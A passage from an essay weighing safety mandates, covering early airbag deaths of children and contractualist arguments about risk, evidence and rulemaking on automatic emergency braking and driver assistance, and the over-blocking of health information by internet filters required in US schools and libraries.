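Evans's conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. Evans valued a life at just under $1 million, mostly for lost work. NHTSA used $3.75 million for stability control, and applying that figure to driver airbags would raise their benefit to nearly $6 billion a year and make them worth their cost. Evans also assumed that airbags slightly increase all but the most severe nonfatal injuries. Evans acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin, and Kahane later estimated that airbags reduce serious injuries by 15%.

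Passenger airbags still cost more than the harm they prevent if we change both assumptions. If we value a life at $3.75 million and assume a 10% reduction in every kind of injury, they would prevent roughly $2.1 billion of harm a year at a cost of $2.9 billion. So Evans was probably wrong about driver airbags, but may well have been right about the passenger airbags of that period.

### How regulators and carmakers reduced the deaths

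Early warnings had little effect on what parents believed. Five years after the first warning, 78% of parents surveyed still thought that a child aged 8 or under could safely ride in front of an airbag. In 1996 NHTSA, carmakers, insurers and safety groups began a much larger campaign to move children to the back seat, and NHTSA ordered more prominent warning labels. By 2002 only 18% of parents thought the front seat was safe, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*.

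Parents also moved young children to the back seat. In crash records from three states, the share of children up to age 3 who were riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001. For children aged 8 to 12, it fell only from 39% to 35%. Deaths from airbags fell by about two thirds in the youngest group and only a little in the oldest, as we would expect if the move to the back seat was responsible. Evans points out that the move also created a risk, because children distract drivers far more than adults do, and a parent may turn round to look at a child in the back.

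In March 1997 NHTSA relaxed its crash test so that carmakers could use less forceful airbags. From 1998 to 2003, investigators confirmed 75 child deaths in 213 million vehicle-years with the old design and 15 in 244 million vehicle-years with the new one, a rate more than 80% lower. Both figures cover the same years, so children's general move to the back seat is unlikely to explain the difference. Drivers and older passengers lost no measurable protection. The regulators had apparently accepted a mostly unnecessary trade-off between protecting adults and protecting children.

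NHTSA also allowed airbag off switches. From 1995 carmakers could put them in pickup trucks and other vehicles with no room for a child seat in the back. From 1998 owners of other vehicles could ask NHTSA for permission to add one, but by August 2002 NHTSA knew of only 12,513 vehicles with an added switch.

The last fix was the advanced airbag, which carmakers phased in from 2003. Most use a weight sensor in the passenger seat to turn the airbag off for a child, and others inflate more gently. By 2009 investigators had confirmed no child deaths caused by these airbags, though Kahane warns that police may have stopped reporting such cases once the issue faded from the news. Deaths of children in the front passenger seat in frontal crashes, whether or not the airbag caused them, fell from 992 per billion vehicle-years with the original airbags to 218 with the weaker ones and 207 with the advanced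 ones. Most of the improvement therefore came before the advanced airbags, and fewer children riding in front presumably contributed to it.

Confirmed deaths of all ages peaked at 52 in 1997 and fell to one in 2008, after which NHTSA stopped publishing regular counts.

### Adding up lives, or answering each person

On the aggregate view, the best rule is the one with the best total outcome, so the law should require airbags if they save far more people than they kill, whoever the victims are. The original design was still wrong on this view, because weaker airbags would have saved about as many adults while killing far fewer children.

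Contractualists object to adding up benefits to different people in this way. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and a person can reject a principle only because of what it does to individuals, not because of its total effect. Suppose we can either save Ann's life or spare many other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann, however many others there are, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this to Kant's idea that we should never treat a person merely as a means.

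Deciding what people can reject is harder when nobody knows who will be hurt. The ex post view compares the harms people finally suffer, while the ex ante view compares each person's prospects at the time of the decision. Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended the ex post view. Frick argued for the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), and Scanlon later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

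In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) sets out Frick's argument before criticising it. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. On the ex post view, we should choose the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children will die if we choose the second, and any one of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

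Frick asks what we would choose for a single child. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 out of 10 and the gamble is worth 9.99, anyone who cared only about that child would take the gamble. The same is true of every other child. So we can justify the gamble to each of them, including those who die, as the best choice for them given what we knew.

But suppose another vaccine cures 999,000 children completely and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom we can identify by their genes. Expected deaths are the same as in the gamble. Frick would still reject this vaccine and choose paralysis instead, because those 1,000 children have no chance of benefiting from it.

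### When everyone's risk falls

In a hypothetical population of a million drivers with identical prospects, 100 die each year. The law then requires airbags, which save 14 of those 100 but kill two drivers who would otherwise have lived. Deaths fall to 88, and each driver's risk falls from 100 to 88 in a million. The requirement is right on the aggregate view because fewer drivers die, and on the ex ante view because every driver's prospects improve.

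The two drivers the airbag kills have a very strong complaint ex post, but the 14 it saves would have an equally strong one if there were no airbags. When complaints are equally strong, Scanlon sides with the larger group (other philosophers dispute this step), so the ex post view probably allows the requirement too.

The ex ante and ex post views disagree when the device prevents only lesser harms. If airbags prevented thousands of broken legs and killed two people, each driver might still accept that small risk beforehand, but on the ex post view the two deaths would rule airbags out. This is a serious problem for the ex post view, because almost everything a government does, including building a road, will eventually kill someone. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma in which ex post objections make most public policy difficult to justify, while ex ante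 reasoning starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) argues that we cannot regulate everyday risks at all without the trade-offs between people that contractualists reject. *The Luckless and the Doomed* nevertheless defends the ex post view as viable.

### When adults gain and children lose

The original passenger airbags resembled a different case. Imagine a million adults and 100,000 children who ride in the front passenger seat, each with a yearly risk of death of 100 in a million. Kahane's percentages then give these results:

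| Group | Deaths without airbags | Deaths with airbags | Change in each person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 adults | 100 | 86 | 14 in a million lower |
| 100,000 children | 10 | 12.2 | 22 in a million higher |

Airbags save about 12 lives overall, so on the aggregate view the law should require them. The law should probably require them on the ex post view too, since somebody dies either way and fewer people die with airbags.

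But on the ex ante view the law should not require airbags, because each child loses more than any adult gains, however many adults benefit. This conclusion depends on the starting risks. If children started with only half the adults' risk, each child would lose 11 in a million, less than an adult gains, and the ex ante view would favour requiring airbags.

A defender of the requirement could reply that children grow up, so someone who spends 12 years as a child passenger and 60 as an adult one might gain over a lifetime. I think this reply has some force when the only choice is between the original airbags and none. It is much weaker when a gentler airbag would protect adults nearly as well, because a child can then reasonably reject the harsher design even if they would accept some kind of airbag.

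The ex ante judgment also depends on how much regulators know. If NHTSA had lumped all 1.1 million passengers together, it would have calculated that each person's risk fell from 100 to about 89 in a million, and nobody would have seemed worse off. The added risk to children appears only when the data are analysed by age, so a regulator could make a rule look fair by skipping that analysis.

Rüger makes a similar objection with an example. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes with heavy glass, slightly disfiguring everyone in them. If you can see who is in the weaker box, contractualists say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weaker box. Counting death as 0, disfigurement as 9.5 and full health as 10,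 each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots the weaker box and 9.52 if he shoots the others. On the ex ante view, you should now let the person in the weaker box die. Rüger finds it absurd that making the boxes opaque could change what is right.

A supporter of the ex ante view could accept this result, since every hostage would have asked you to take the gamble. Frick answers the worry about convenient ignorance by holding that we need to spend only a reasonable amount on finding out who is at risk. That seems a good answer in NHTSA's case, because comparing children with adults costs little, and an agency that failed to do it could not plead ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting a complaint for objective risk but not for mere ignorance about who will be harmed.

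### Victims with names

When Congress passed the law, nobody could identify the people airbags would kill or save. Afterwards investigators recorded each dead child's age, weight and injuries, but still nobody could name the people who had been saved. Reports about the victims will therefore make airbags seem worse than they are. Evans adds that the estimated benefit is a net figure. If 90 drivers die instead of 100, some of those 90 would have lived without the airbag.

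Some philosophers think we should give priority to identified people. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless we rescue him. The same money could instead make the mine safer, cutting the risk of death for each of 100 future workers from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because someone facing certain death has a stronger claim than anyone whose risk would fall by two percentage points. But if there were 1,000 future workers, the money would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that the ex ante view then goes too far, and that we need other principles that account for the total loss of life. Rüger replies that if contractualists can add such principles whenever their theory gives the wrong answer, the theory itself contributes little. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes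 more mildly that the ex ante view identifies something important but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

Frick would save Jones because of the strength of Jones's claim, not because we know his name. The same reasoning applies to infants in rear-facing seats. Nobody could say in 1991 which infants would die, but anyone could see that infants in these seats faced a much higher risk than other passengers, which gave them a stronger claim to protection.

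Victims may also have a claim to compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why they are owed it. If a rule was justifiable to someone beforehand, their family seems to have no grounds for complaint afterwards. Yet many people would think that the family of a child killed by a compulsory airbag deserves compensation.

### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

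Some airbags kill people, and others fail to inflate. In 2002 at least 719 American drivers died in head-on impacts in seats where the airbag had not inflated. That is far more than the 230 people NHTSA had confirmed by then as killed by airbags since 1990. Designers have to trade one kind of death against the other, because an airbag that inflates in milder crashes will kill more people who were in little danger, while one that inflates only in harder ones will fail to help some people it could have saved.

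Most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Ricardo Martinez, a physician who ran NHTSA from 1994 to 1999, recalled that "the priority was to do no harm." But the agency didn't follow this principle strictly, since it kept requiring airbags while it fixed them.

Contractualists have a reason to distinguish an airbag that fails to inflate from one that kills. A driver who dies when the airbag fails to inflate would usually have died without one too, so the requirement hasn't made that driver worse off, whereas a child killed by an airbag would have lived without it. The distinction is less clear if the victim relied on the safeguard, as when a driver doesn't wear a seat belt because the car has an airbag. The same question arises about deaths after chatbot safeguards failed.

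Whether the airbag requirement was justified depends partly on how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Suppose that one device saves 12 people and kills nobody, and another saves 14 and kills two. Both save 12 people on net, so even a slight preference for not causing deaths favours the first. Airbags as a whole saved about 95 people for each one they killed, so to reject the requirement we would have to count a death caused as about 95 times as bad as a death not prevented. Very few people would weight it that heavily. For passenger airbags in November 1996, a weight of about five would have been enough, and a reasonable person might well accept that weight.

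### Does an off switch change the verdict?

An off switch lets people who fear the airbag disable it, but many people misused the switch. In a survey of 3,182 pickup trucks in 2000, the airbag was on for 26% of front passengers aged 1 to 6 and for 70% of those aged 11 or 12. It was off for 15% of those aged 20 to 59, who would have been safer with it on.

Kahane estimates that by the end of 2012 the switches had saved 22 children, but 114 adults had died because the airbag was off. Judged by total lives, this is a bad result, unless the trucks would otherwise have had no passenger airbags. Kahane thinks this is quite possible, at least until advanced airbags arrived. If so, the switches deserve some credit for the 453 adults whom passenger airbags saved in those trucks.

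The switch matters more to a contractualist. An adult who knowingly turned the airbag off has little ground for complaint against the law. A child has no such choice and depends on the driver to remember the switch, which is unnecessary with an advanced airbag. The survey found four infants riding in front of an airbag that was on, and in each case the driver had borrowed the truck or wrongly believed that the switch was off.

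## Automatic braking and driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems use sensors and software to help prevent crashes, and some act many times on an ordinary trip. An airbag deploys only in a crash, so most drivers never find out how well theirs works. Driver-assistance systems also differ in how much of the driving they leave to the driver, which affects how people respond to them.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted. Most drivers rarely experience it, and a sudden stop is unpleasant, so they have little to gain by relying on it. AEB should provoke little risk compensation by Hedlund's factors. Its most worrying known failure is braking when nothing is in the way, which may cause the driver behind to hit the car.

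Warning systems beep or flash when the car drifts out of its lane, gets too close to the vehicle ahead or has another vehicle in its blind spot. They can prevent a crash only if the driver reacts. Because drivers get these warnings often, they may learn to check their mirrors more carefully, or they may come to rely on the warnings and look at their phones until the car beeps.

Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. The driver's main job is then to notice when the system is about to make a mistake. This is dull work, and it gets harder to stay alert as mistakes become rarer. Not paying attention also has an immediate reward, since the driver can read messages instead. The main danger is therefore overreliance rather than faster driving. (People who approve an AI coding agent's actions one after another face a similar problem.)

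### Fewer crashes in Texas

*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) is the most ambitious study of these systems in ordinary use. It linked every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to police crash reports, and used vehicle identification numbers to identify each car's trim level, or version of the model. Carmakers often added driver assistance to the expensive versions first. For example, the top version of the Acura MDX had it from the 2015 model year and the middle version from 2018, while the basic version did not have it during the study period.

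This staggered introduction helps separate the effect of driver assistance from that of other changes to the model. Suppose the 2015 top version has 20% fewer crashes than the 2014 one, and the basic version has 7% fewer. The 7% probably reflects changes to the whole model, so we should attribute only the rest of the top version's reduction to driver assistance. Dividing 0.80 by 0.93 gives 0.86, so that remaining reduction is 14%.

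With this method, Maheshri and colleagues found that driver assistance reduced single-vehicle crashes by 14% and crashes between vehicles by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by about a third, though the plausible range is wide, from about 5% to about 50%. They found no clear effect on fatal crashes between vehicles, where the plausible range is from a 22% reduction to a 28% increase.

These figures measure effectiveness, so they already include any extra crashes from speeding or texting. They are also based on crashes rather than crashes per mile, so they include the effect of any extra driving. (In the 14 counties with odometer records, cars with driver assistance were driven about 4% more miles, which could easily be chance.) But the study doesn't measure what the systems would have achieved if nobody had changed their behaviour, so we can't use it to work out how much drivers compensated.

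Two of the researchers, Winston and Maheshri, had earlier concluded that drivers fully offset the benefits of airbags and antilock brakes. For that work they used a small survey and had to model why each driver had chosen a particular car. The Texas study covers 6,268 types of vehicle and compares versions of the same model, so it has far more data and depends less on explaining individual choices. The devices also differ, because antilock brakes help only a driver who is already braking, whereas AEB can brake for someone who is not watching the road.

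The Texas study also has weaknesses. Safer drivers might have switched to the top version once it had driver assistance. Maheshri and colleagues checked the characteristics of more than 200,000 owners and found mostly small differences, and early and late adopters had similar crash rates before they switched. It is harder to rule out some other safety improvement that reached the same version in the same year. The published equation also has no term for how many cars of each type were on the road, so a change in sales could distort the result. A decrease in the top versions' share of sales would exaggerate the benefit, and the researchers' finding that the share did not increase does not rule out a decrease.

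The study also can't isolate the effect of AEB, because it treats automatic braking, cruise control, lane warnings and blind-spot systems as a package. AEB is mainly meant to stop a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but the largest reduction was in single-vehicle crashes. Maheshri and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that the law should require either the package or AEB alone, partly because nobody has yet compared the benefits they found with the cost of installation.

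Better evidence on AEB alone comes from PARTS, a partnership through which carmakers share data with NHTSA. In January 2025 it reported that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in 2015–2017 models and by 52% in 2021–2023 models. These reductions are compatible with the 11% in Texas, since many crashes between vehicles are not rear-end crashes. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced frontal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

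### Some warnings make drivers less careful

Yang, Agarwal and Konana looked at driving behaviour directly, using data that a carmaker had collected from 195,743 American cars. They counted a speeding incident when a car went much faster than the average on the same stretch of road (by more than one standard deviation), and hard braking when it slowed by more than 6 mph in a second. New Atlas' *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving* reports how cars with each type of warning compared with cars that had none:

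| Warnings in the car | Speeding incidents | Hard braking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision and lane departure | 5% more | 6% more | 15% fewer |
| Blind spot only | 9% fewer | Nearly 7% fewer | 19% fewer |

The researchers had predicted the difference. They argue that an urgent alarm triggers a quick, automatic reaction, and that frequent alarms make drivers feel the car is looking after them. A blind-spot light, they argue, only provides information, which gives drivers a chance to reflect and improve. Both effects grew slightly over time, so drivers don't seem to have been reacting only to the novelty.

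The harm formula gives a rough estimate of these effects if we assume that crash risk rises in proportion to speeding incidents. The collision and lane warnings would prevent about 19% of crashes if drivers' behaviour stayed the same, but their extra speeding reduces that to 15%. Blind-spot warnings would prevent about 11% directly, and more careful driving would bring the total to 19%. The assumption is crude, but the estimates show that changes in behaviour can contribute a large part of a safeguard's benefit as well as reduce it.

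Hard braking is ambiguous evidence of risk compensation, however, because a driver who brakes hard after a collision warning may be careless or may be heeding the warning. The extra speeding is better evidence, although people who chose to buy these cars may have differed from other drivers in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

An Israeli study, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, examined speeding tickets for 2.6 million cars in 2018. Car models with warnings for lane departure, short following distance or pedestrians had 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, after adjusting for the number of cars, distance travelled and broad type of car. When the researchers also accounted for parking tickets, the association remained only among models whose drivers got parking tickets. They concluded that the warnings encourage speeding mainly among people who already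 tend to break the rules.

That would matter for a mandate, as it did for seat belts, because a law also reaches reckless drivers. But the evidence is weak. The researchers had tickets for each car model, not each driver, so they couldn't tell whether the same people were speeding and parking illegally. They used each model's total number of parking tickets, and popular models collect more tickets of both kinds. They adjusted for this, but perhaps not completely. They didn't adjust for the car's age or engine power, and newer or faster cars may attract people who like to speed.

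The same paper cites other research with mixed results. One study of everyday driving found no change in hard braking among drivers with collision warnings, while a simulator study found riskier driving with assistance systems. In a third study, older drivers who got a package that included collision warnings drove many more hours and longer distances than before. The extra driving may be good for them, but because of it, a fall in crashes per mile would overstate how much safer they were.

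### Drivers who stop watching

In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but doesn't write vehicle rules, published reports on two fatal crashes involving partial automation. According to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the NTSB blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the system. It recommended that NHTSA write safety rules for Level 2 systems, but NHTSA had not responded by midyear.

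Two crashes can't show how common overreliance is. In a survey cited in the Israeli paper, people who used driver assistance knew little about what it could do and trusted it far too much. Dunn and colleagues studied video of people driving and found that experienced owners were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when partial automation was on, but people new to the technology were not. A short trial could therefore miss the problem, because drivers may supervise well until they have seen the system work for a few months.

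Telling drivers to pay attention is unlikely to be enough when the system makes attention seem unnecessary. The Texas results don't show whether partial automation is safe, because a package of features can reduce crashes overall even if one of them increases crashes. The case for requiring automatic emergency braking is separate, since a car can have it without steering for the driver.

### What the automatic-braking rule requires

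In 2021 Congress ordered a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), published that November, made small changes and answered carmakers' objections. It kept the compliance date of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

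Under the rule, a car must warn the driver and brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at speeds from about 6 to 90 mph, and for a pedestrian at up to about 45 mph. On a test track, it must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and it must avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and in the dark. Two further tests check that it doesn't brake when there is no danger. The system must alert the driver if it detects a fault that stops it from meeting the standard.

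NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year, and that its benefits would be 17 to 21 times its costs (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

About 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB, partly because carmakers made a voluntary commitment in 2016. NHTSA cited high voluntary adoption as one of its reasons for putting off a decision on antilock brakes. For AEB, the agency argued that the systems people were already buying weren't good enough. The rule is "technology-forcing", meaning it requires performance most cars on sale could not yet achieve.

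### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, argued that the tests were too hard. In NHTSA's 2023 research, only one car avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the average new car and that its makers hadn't designed it to meet the rule. The technology was also improving quickly. In an insurance institute's test at 43.5 mph, 10% of 2023 models avoided the target on every run, compared with 56% of 2024 models.

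Carmakers also asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, explaining that the standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts because human test drivers differ in how hard they press the pedal, whereas AEB tests use automatic braking or a robot. This reasoning about drivers is fair, but sensors still vary naturally in what they detect.

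A more serious objection was that cars would produce false positives, braking for a danger that isn't there. To avoid a crash at higher speed, a car must start braking earlier, when it is less clear what will happen. A pedestrian may stop at the kerb, or the driver ahead may turn off the road. The Alliance calculated that in one pedestrian test a car would have about 0.35 seconds to detect the person and begin braking, less time than a human driver behind would need to react.

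NHTSA called the objection speculative because the carmakers had no data showing that false positives would become more common. But the agency also had no data showing that they wouldn't, and its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. In the harm formula, the agency left n unchanged while counting the benefit of a higher e.

NHTSA's best reply was that the benefits far exceeded the costs. If the benefits are 17 times as large, false positives would have to cancel about 94% of them before the rule cost more than it was worth, which seems unlikely. But the reply doesn't answer the fairness objection, because the person hit from behind may gain little from the other car's brakes.

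The Alliance compared false positives to the dangerous early airbags and argued that NHTSA should fix the AEB standard rather than rely on recalls. NHTSA rejected the comparison, arguing that early airbags had to inflate with dangerous force to meet the airbag standard, whereas nothing in the AEB rule requires a car to brake for no reason. NHTSA is right if better sensors can reduce both missed dangers and false positives. But if carmakers can pass only by making existing sensors more sensitive, the rule will predictably cause more false positives, as the airbag standard caused deaths.

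Volkswagen and Toyota suggested allowing contact at up to 10 km/h (6.2 mph) in the tests. NHTSA calculated that in collisions with pedestrians this would lead to one more death, three more serious injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries a year, a loss of 4.9% of the rule's benefits for pedestrians. It also expected some loss in collisions between vehicles, but its data were too poor for a precise estimate.

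Carmakers also wanted drivers to be able to switch AEB off, for example on a racetrack or during a parade. Volkswagen provided data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers had turned AEB off on fewer than 0.005% of trips. NHTSA wasn't persuaded that Americans would behave the same way, and the rule bans a switch whose only purpose is to disable AEB. Judging by the European data, though, a switch would probably lead to few additional deaths, and it would give drivers some protection from a system that keeps braking for no reason. Airbag switches did worse, partly because many drivers left them in the wrong position.

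### The proposed delay

The Alliance's president called NHTSA's refusal to relax the tests "a disastrous decision", and the group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The following month the court paused the case while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031, or September 2032 for small manufacturers. The change isn't final, although NHTSA's press release is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the 2029 deadline still applies as of early December 2026.

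NHTSA explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests of 2025 models, cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for data on false positives and the dangers of unexpected braking, which neither it nor the carmakers had in 2024.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because most new cars have some form of AEB and the original deadline gave the industry more than five years, from 2024 to 2029, to comply. But the share of cars with AEB doesn't show how many could pass the new tests.

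A looser rule that took effect in 2029 and allowed low-speed contact might save more lives than a strict rule starting in either 2029 or 2031. By NHTSA's figures, allowing low-speed contact would lose about a twentieth of the benefits for pedestrians each year, plus an uncertain amount in other crashes. Delaying the strict rule until 2031 would lose all of its benefits for two model years of cars. In NHTSA's 2023 research, the best car's only failures were collisions at about 3 mph or less, so it would have passed the looser test. If most other cars could also pass it by 2029, the looser rule would probably do more good over the following decade, and NHTSA could still tighten it later.

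## Internet filters in US schools and libraries

Like automatic brakes, internet filters can miss some dangers and react to some harmless things. In December 2000, Congress nevertheless passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which made filters a condition of federal funding for schools and libraries. In a test published two years later, filters blocked about nine in ten pornographic pages. But when researchers asked teenagers what they had seen online, there was little or no difference between homes with and without filters.

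### What the law requires

The Act makes filtering a condition of accepting E-rate discounts, a federal subsidy for internet access in schools and libraries. According to *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a guide from the FCC, which runs the subsidy, recipients must certify that they block pictures that are obscene or child pornography and, on computers that minors use, pictures that are "harmful to minors". (A minor is anyone under 17, according to EduTech, a technology service for North Dakota schools.) Schools must also monitor what minors do online and teach them how to behave there.

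Libraries that take certain federal grants have to filter too. They could refuse the money, but many relied on it. A library that accepted a discount for a single computer had to filter all its computers, even those that only staff used.

Few libraries had chosen to install filters on their own. In 2000, almost 17% had them on at least some terminals, and 7% had them on every terminal. PBS (2002) reported in December 2002 that 73% of schools used filters, but the Act was two years old by then, and some schools may have installed them to comply.

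### How the filters worked

The American Library Association and others sued over the library requirement, and a three-judge court held an eight-day trial. According to the court's opinion, *American Library Association, Inc. v. United States*, by Becker (2002), filters looked up the address of each requested web page in a list of 200,000 to 600,000 addresses, sorted into 30 or more categories such as "Gambling" and "Sex". Each library chose which categories to block. The companies kept their lists secret, so libraries didn't know exactly what they were blocking.

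A company built its list by searching the web for keywords and following links from the pages it found. Software then sorted the pages by the words on them, and employees checked most of the results. The Act is about pictures, but the software could read only text, so it could easily miss a page of pornographic images with no words. The web was also growing by about 1.5 million pages a day, while each company had between eight and a few dozen reviewers.

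To keep up, the companies took shortcuts that blocked harmless pages. They often judged a whole site by its home page. One filter labelled everything in Salon "Sex, Profanity" because the magazine ran a regular column about sex. Companies also blocked translation services and archives because people could use them to get round the filter. They rarely rechecked a page after classifying it.

Any given filtering software has a trade-off between missing pornography and blocking harmless pages. A filter that blocks every page containing the word "sex" will miss little pornography but block a lot of health advice. One that blocks only pages containing the phrase "free pictures of people having sex" will block little health advice but miss a lot of pornography.

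### The trial court's findings

Cory Finnell, an expert witness for the government, reviewed the sites that filters had blocked in three public libraries. In Tacoma, Washington, 53 of 836 blocked sites (6%) didn't fit the filter company's own definitions. The same was true of 27 of 185 (15%) in Westerville, Ohio. The court treated these figures as minimums, partly because the companies' definitions covered far more than the Act did.

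Finnell also estimated how much the filters missed, but the court rejected his method. He checked sites that the Westerville filter had let through and found that only one in 159 should have been blocked. Most sites that library users visit are harmless, so this number would be low even for a poor filter. Suppose people visit 1,010 sites, 10 of them pornographic, and the filter misses two of the 10. Its miss rate is 20%, but Finnell's method would give 0.2%.

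Benjamin Edelman, an expert for the plaintiffs, ran more than 500,000 web addresses, mostly from innocent categories such as "Government", through four filters. He found 6,777 that at least one filter blocked, and reviewers judged about two thirds of a random sample of these suitable for a library. The blocked sites included a cancer treatment centre, a Christian orphanage in Honduras, a fly-fishing outfitter and a site about bad breath, which all four filters blocked. After Edelman published the list, one company unblocked about 93% of the pages it had blocked, which suggests that many errors were easy to fix once outsiders could see them.

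Library users rarely reported such errors. Westerville's 27 wrongly blocked sites came from three days of records, yet the library had received fewer than 10 unblocking requests since 1999. Becker concluded that people were reluctant to ask. One witness said he would have been too embarrassed to ask a librarian to turn off the filter so that he could research breast surgery for his mother. Few complaints are therefore poor evidence that a filter makes few mistakes.

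In May 2002 the court struck down the library requirement. It held that no library could comply without blocking a great deal of legal speech, and that less restrictive options existed, such as letting minors use unfiltered computers only with a parent's consent.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc.* (2003) reversed that decision by six votes to three, but no opinion had a majority. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, accepted that filters block harmless pages. He reasoned that libraries have always chosen what to offer, and that most already left pornography off their shelves. Since nobody can review every page on the web, he considered it reasonable to exclude whole categories. He added that Congress could decide what to subsidise, and that a library that wanted unfiltered access could pay for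 it without federal help.

Rehnquist thought users could easily get wrongly blocked pages unblocked. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that an adult could ask a librarian to turn off the filter without giving a reason. Rehnquist dismissed the concern that asking might be embarrassing, saying the Constitution doesn't guarantee access to information without embarrassment.

This assurance probably decided the case. Justice Kennedy wrote that if librarians would turn off the filter for adults without significant delay, "there is little to this case." Justice Breyer considered whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's aims, and found that having to ask was a fairly small burden, like requesting a book from closed stacks. If both had sided with the dissenters, the Court would have struck down the law 5–4. Kennedy and Breyer also left room for a later challenge if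 libraries made it hard for adults to get past the filter.

Justice Stevens replied that people can't know whether a blocked page is worth asking for until they have seen it. He compared filtering to keeping part of a library's collection in unmarked, locked rooms. He also thought filters would give parents a "false sense of security", because some pornography would still get through.

Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, would have upheld the law if it had affected only children. He objected that the Act says a library "may" turn off the filter for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes" but does not require it to do so whenever an adult asks. That is the more natural reading of the text. Congress could have avoided the problem by giving adults a right to unfiltered access, or by letting libraries keep some unfiltered terminals for adults only.

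Teenagers could ask a librarian to unblock a particular site, but under the E-rate rules only adults could have the whole filter turned off. How strictly the school or library has set the filter therefore matters a great deal for teenagers.

### What a stricter setting gains and costs

The best measurements from this period come from *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2002. They ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, imitating teenagers, and sorted the results into 2,467 health pages, 516 pornographic pages and 1,004 others. They also listed 586 top health sites for teenagers. They then tested seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three levels of strictness. The table shows the average results.

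| Setting | Pornography blocked | Pornography missed | Health information blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 9% | 24% |

(The last column gives shares of all the health pages tested, whereas Finnell's 6% and 15% were shares of blocked sites, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

If a filter checks 1,000 pornographic pages and 1,000 health pages, its least restrictive setting blocks 870 of the pornographic pages and 14 of the health pages. The moderate setting blocks another 30 pornographic pages and another 36 health pages, or about one more health page for each extra pornographic page. The strictest setting blocks only 10 more pornographic pages than the moderate setting but 190 more health pages, or 19 for each. The 19 is rough because rounding matters when the gain is only one percentage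 point, but the ratio clearly rises steeply.

The strictest setting lets through nearly a third less pornography than the loosest, 9% instead of 13%, which could be an argument for strict filtering. Whether that justifies blocking more health pages depends partly on who needs them. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up for some searches, such as "condoms" and "gay". The Advocate's *Study* (2002) reports that the strictest setting blocked about half of all sexual health sites. At one setting or another, the filters blocked a government page on sexually transmitted diseases and another on birth control.

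The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. At the least restrictive setting, all the filters blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health information. Kaiser Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says* reports that only one of the 20 school districts and library systems polled for the study used that setting. Stricter settings may be more common because parents are likely to complain about pornography on a school computer, while a pupil who can't open a page about contraception will probably say nothing.

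### What young people actually saw

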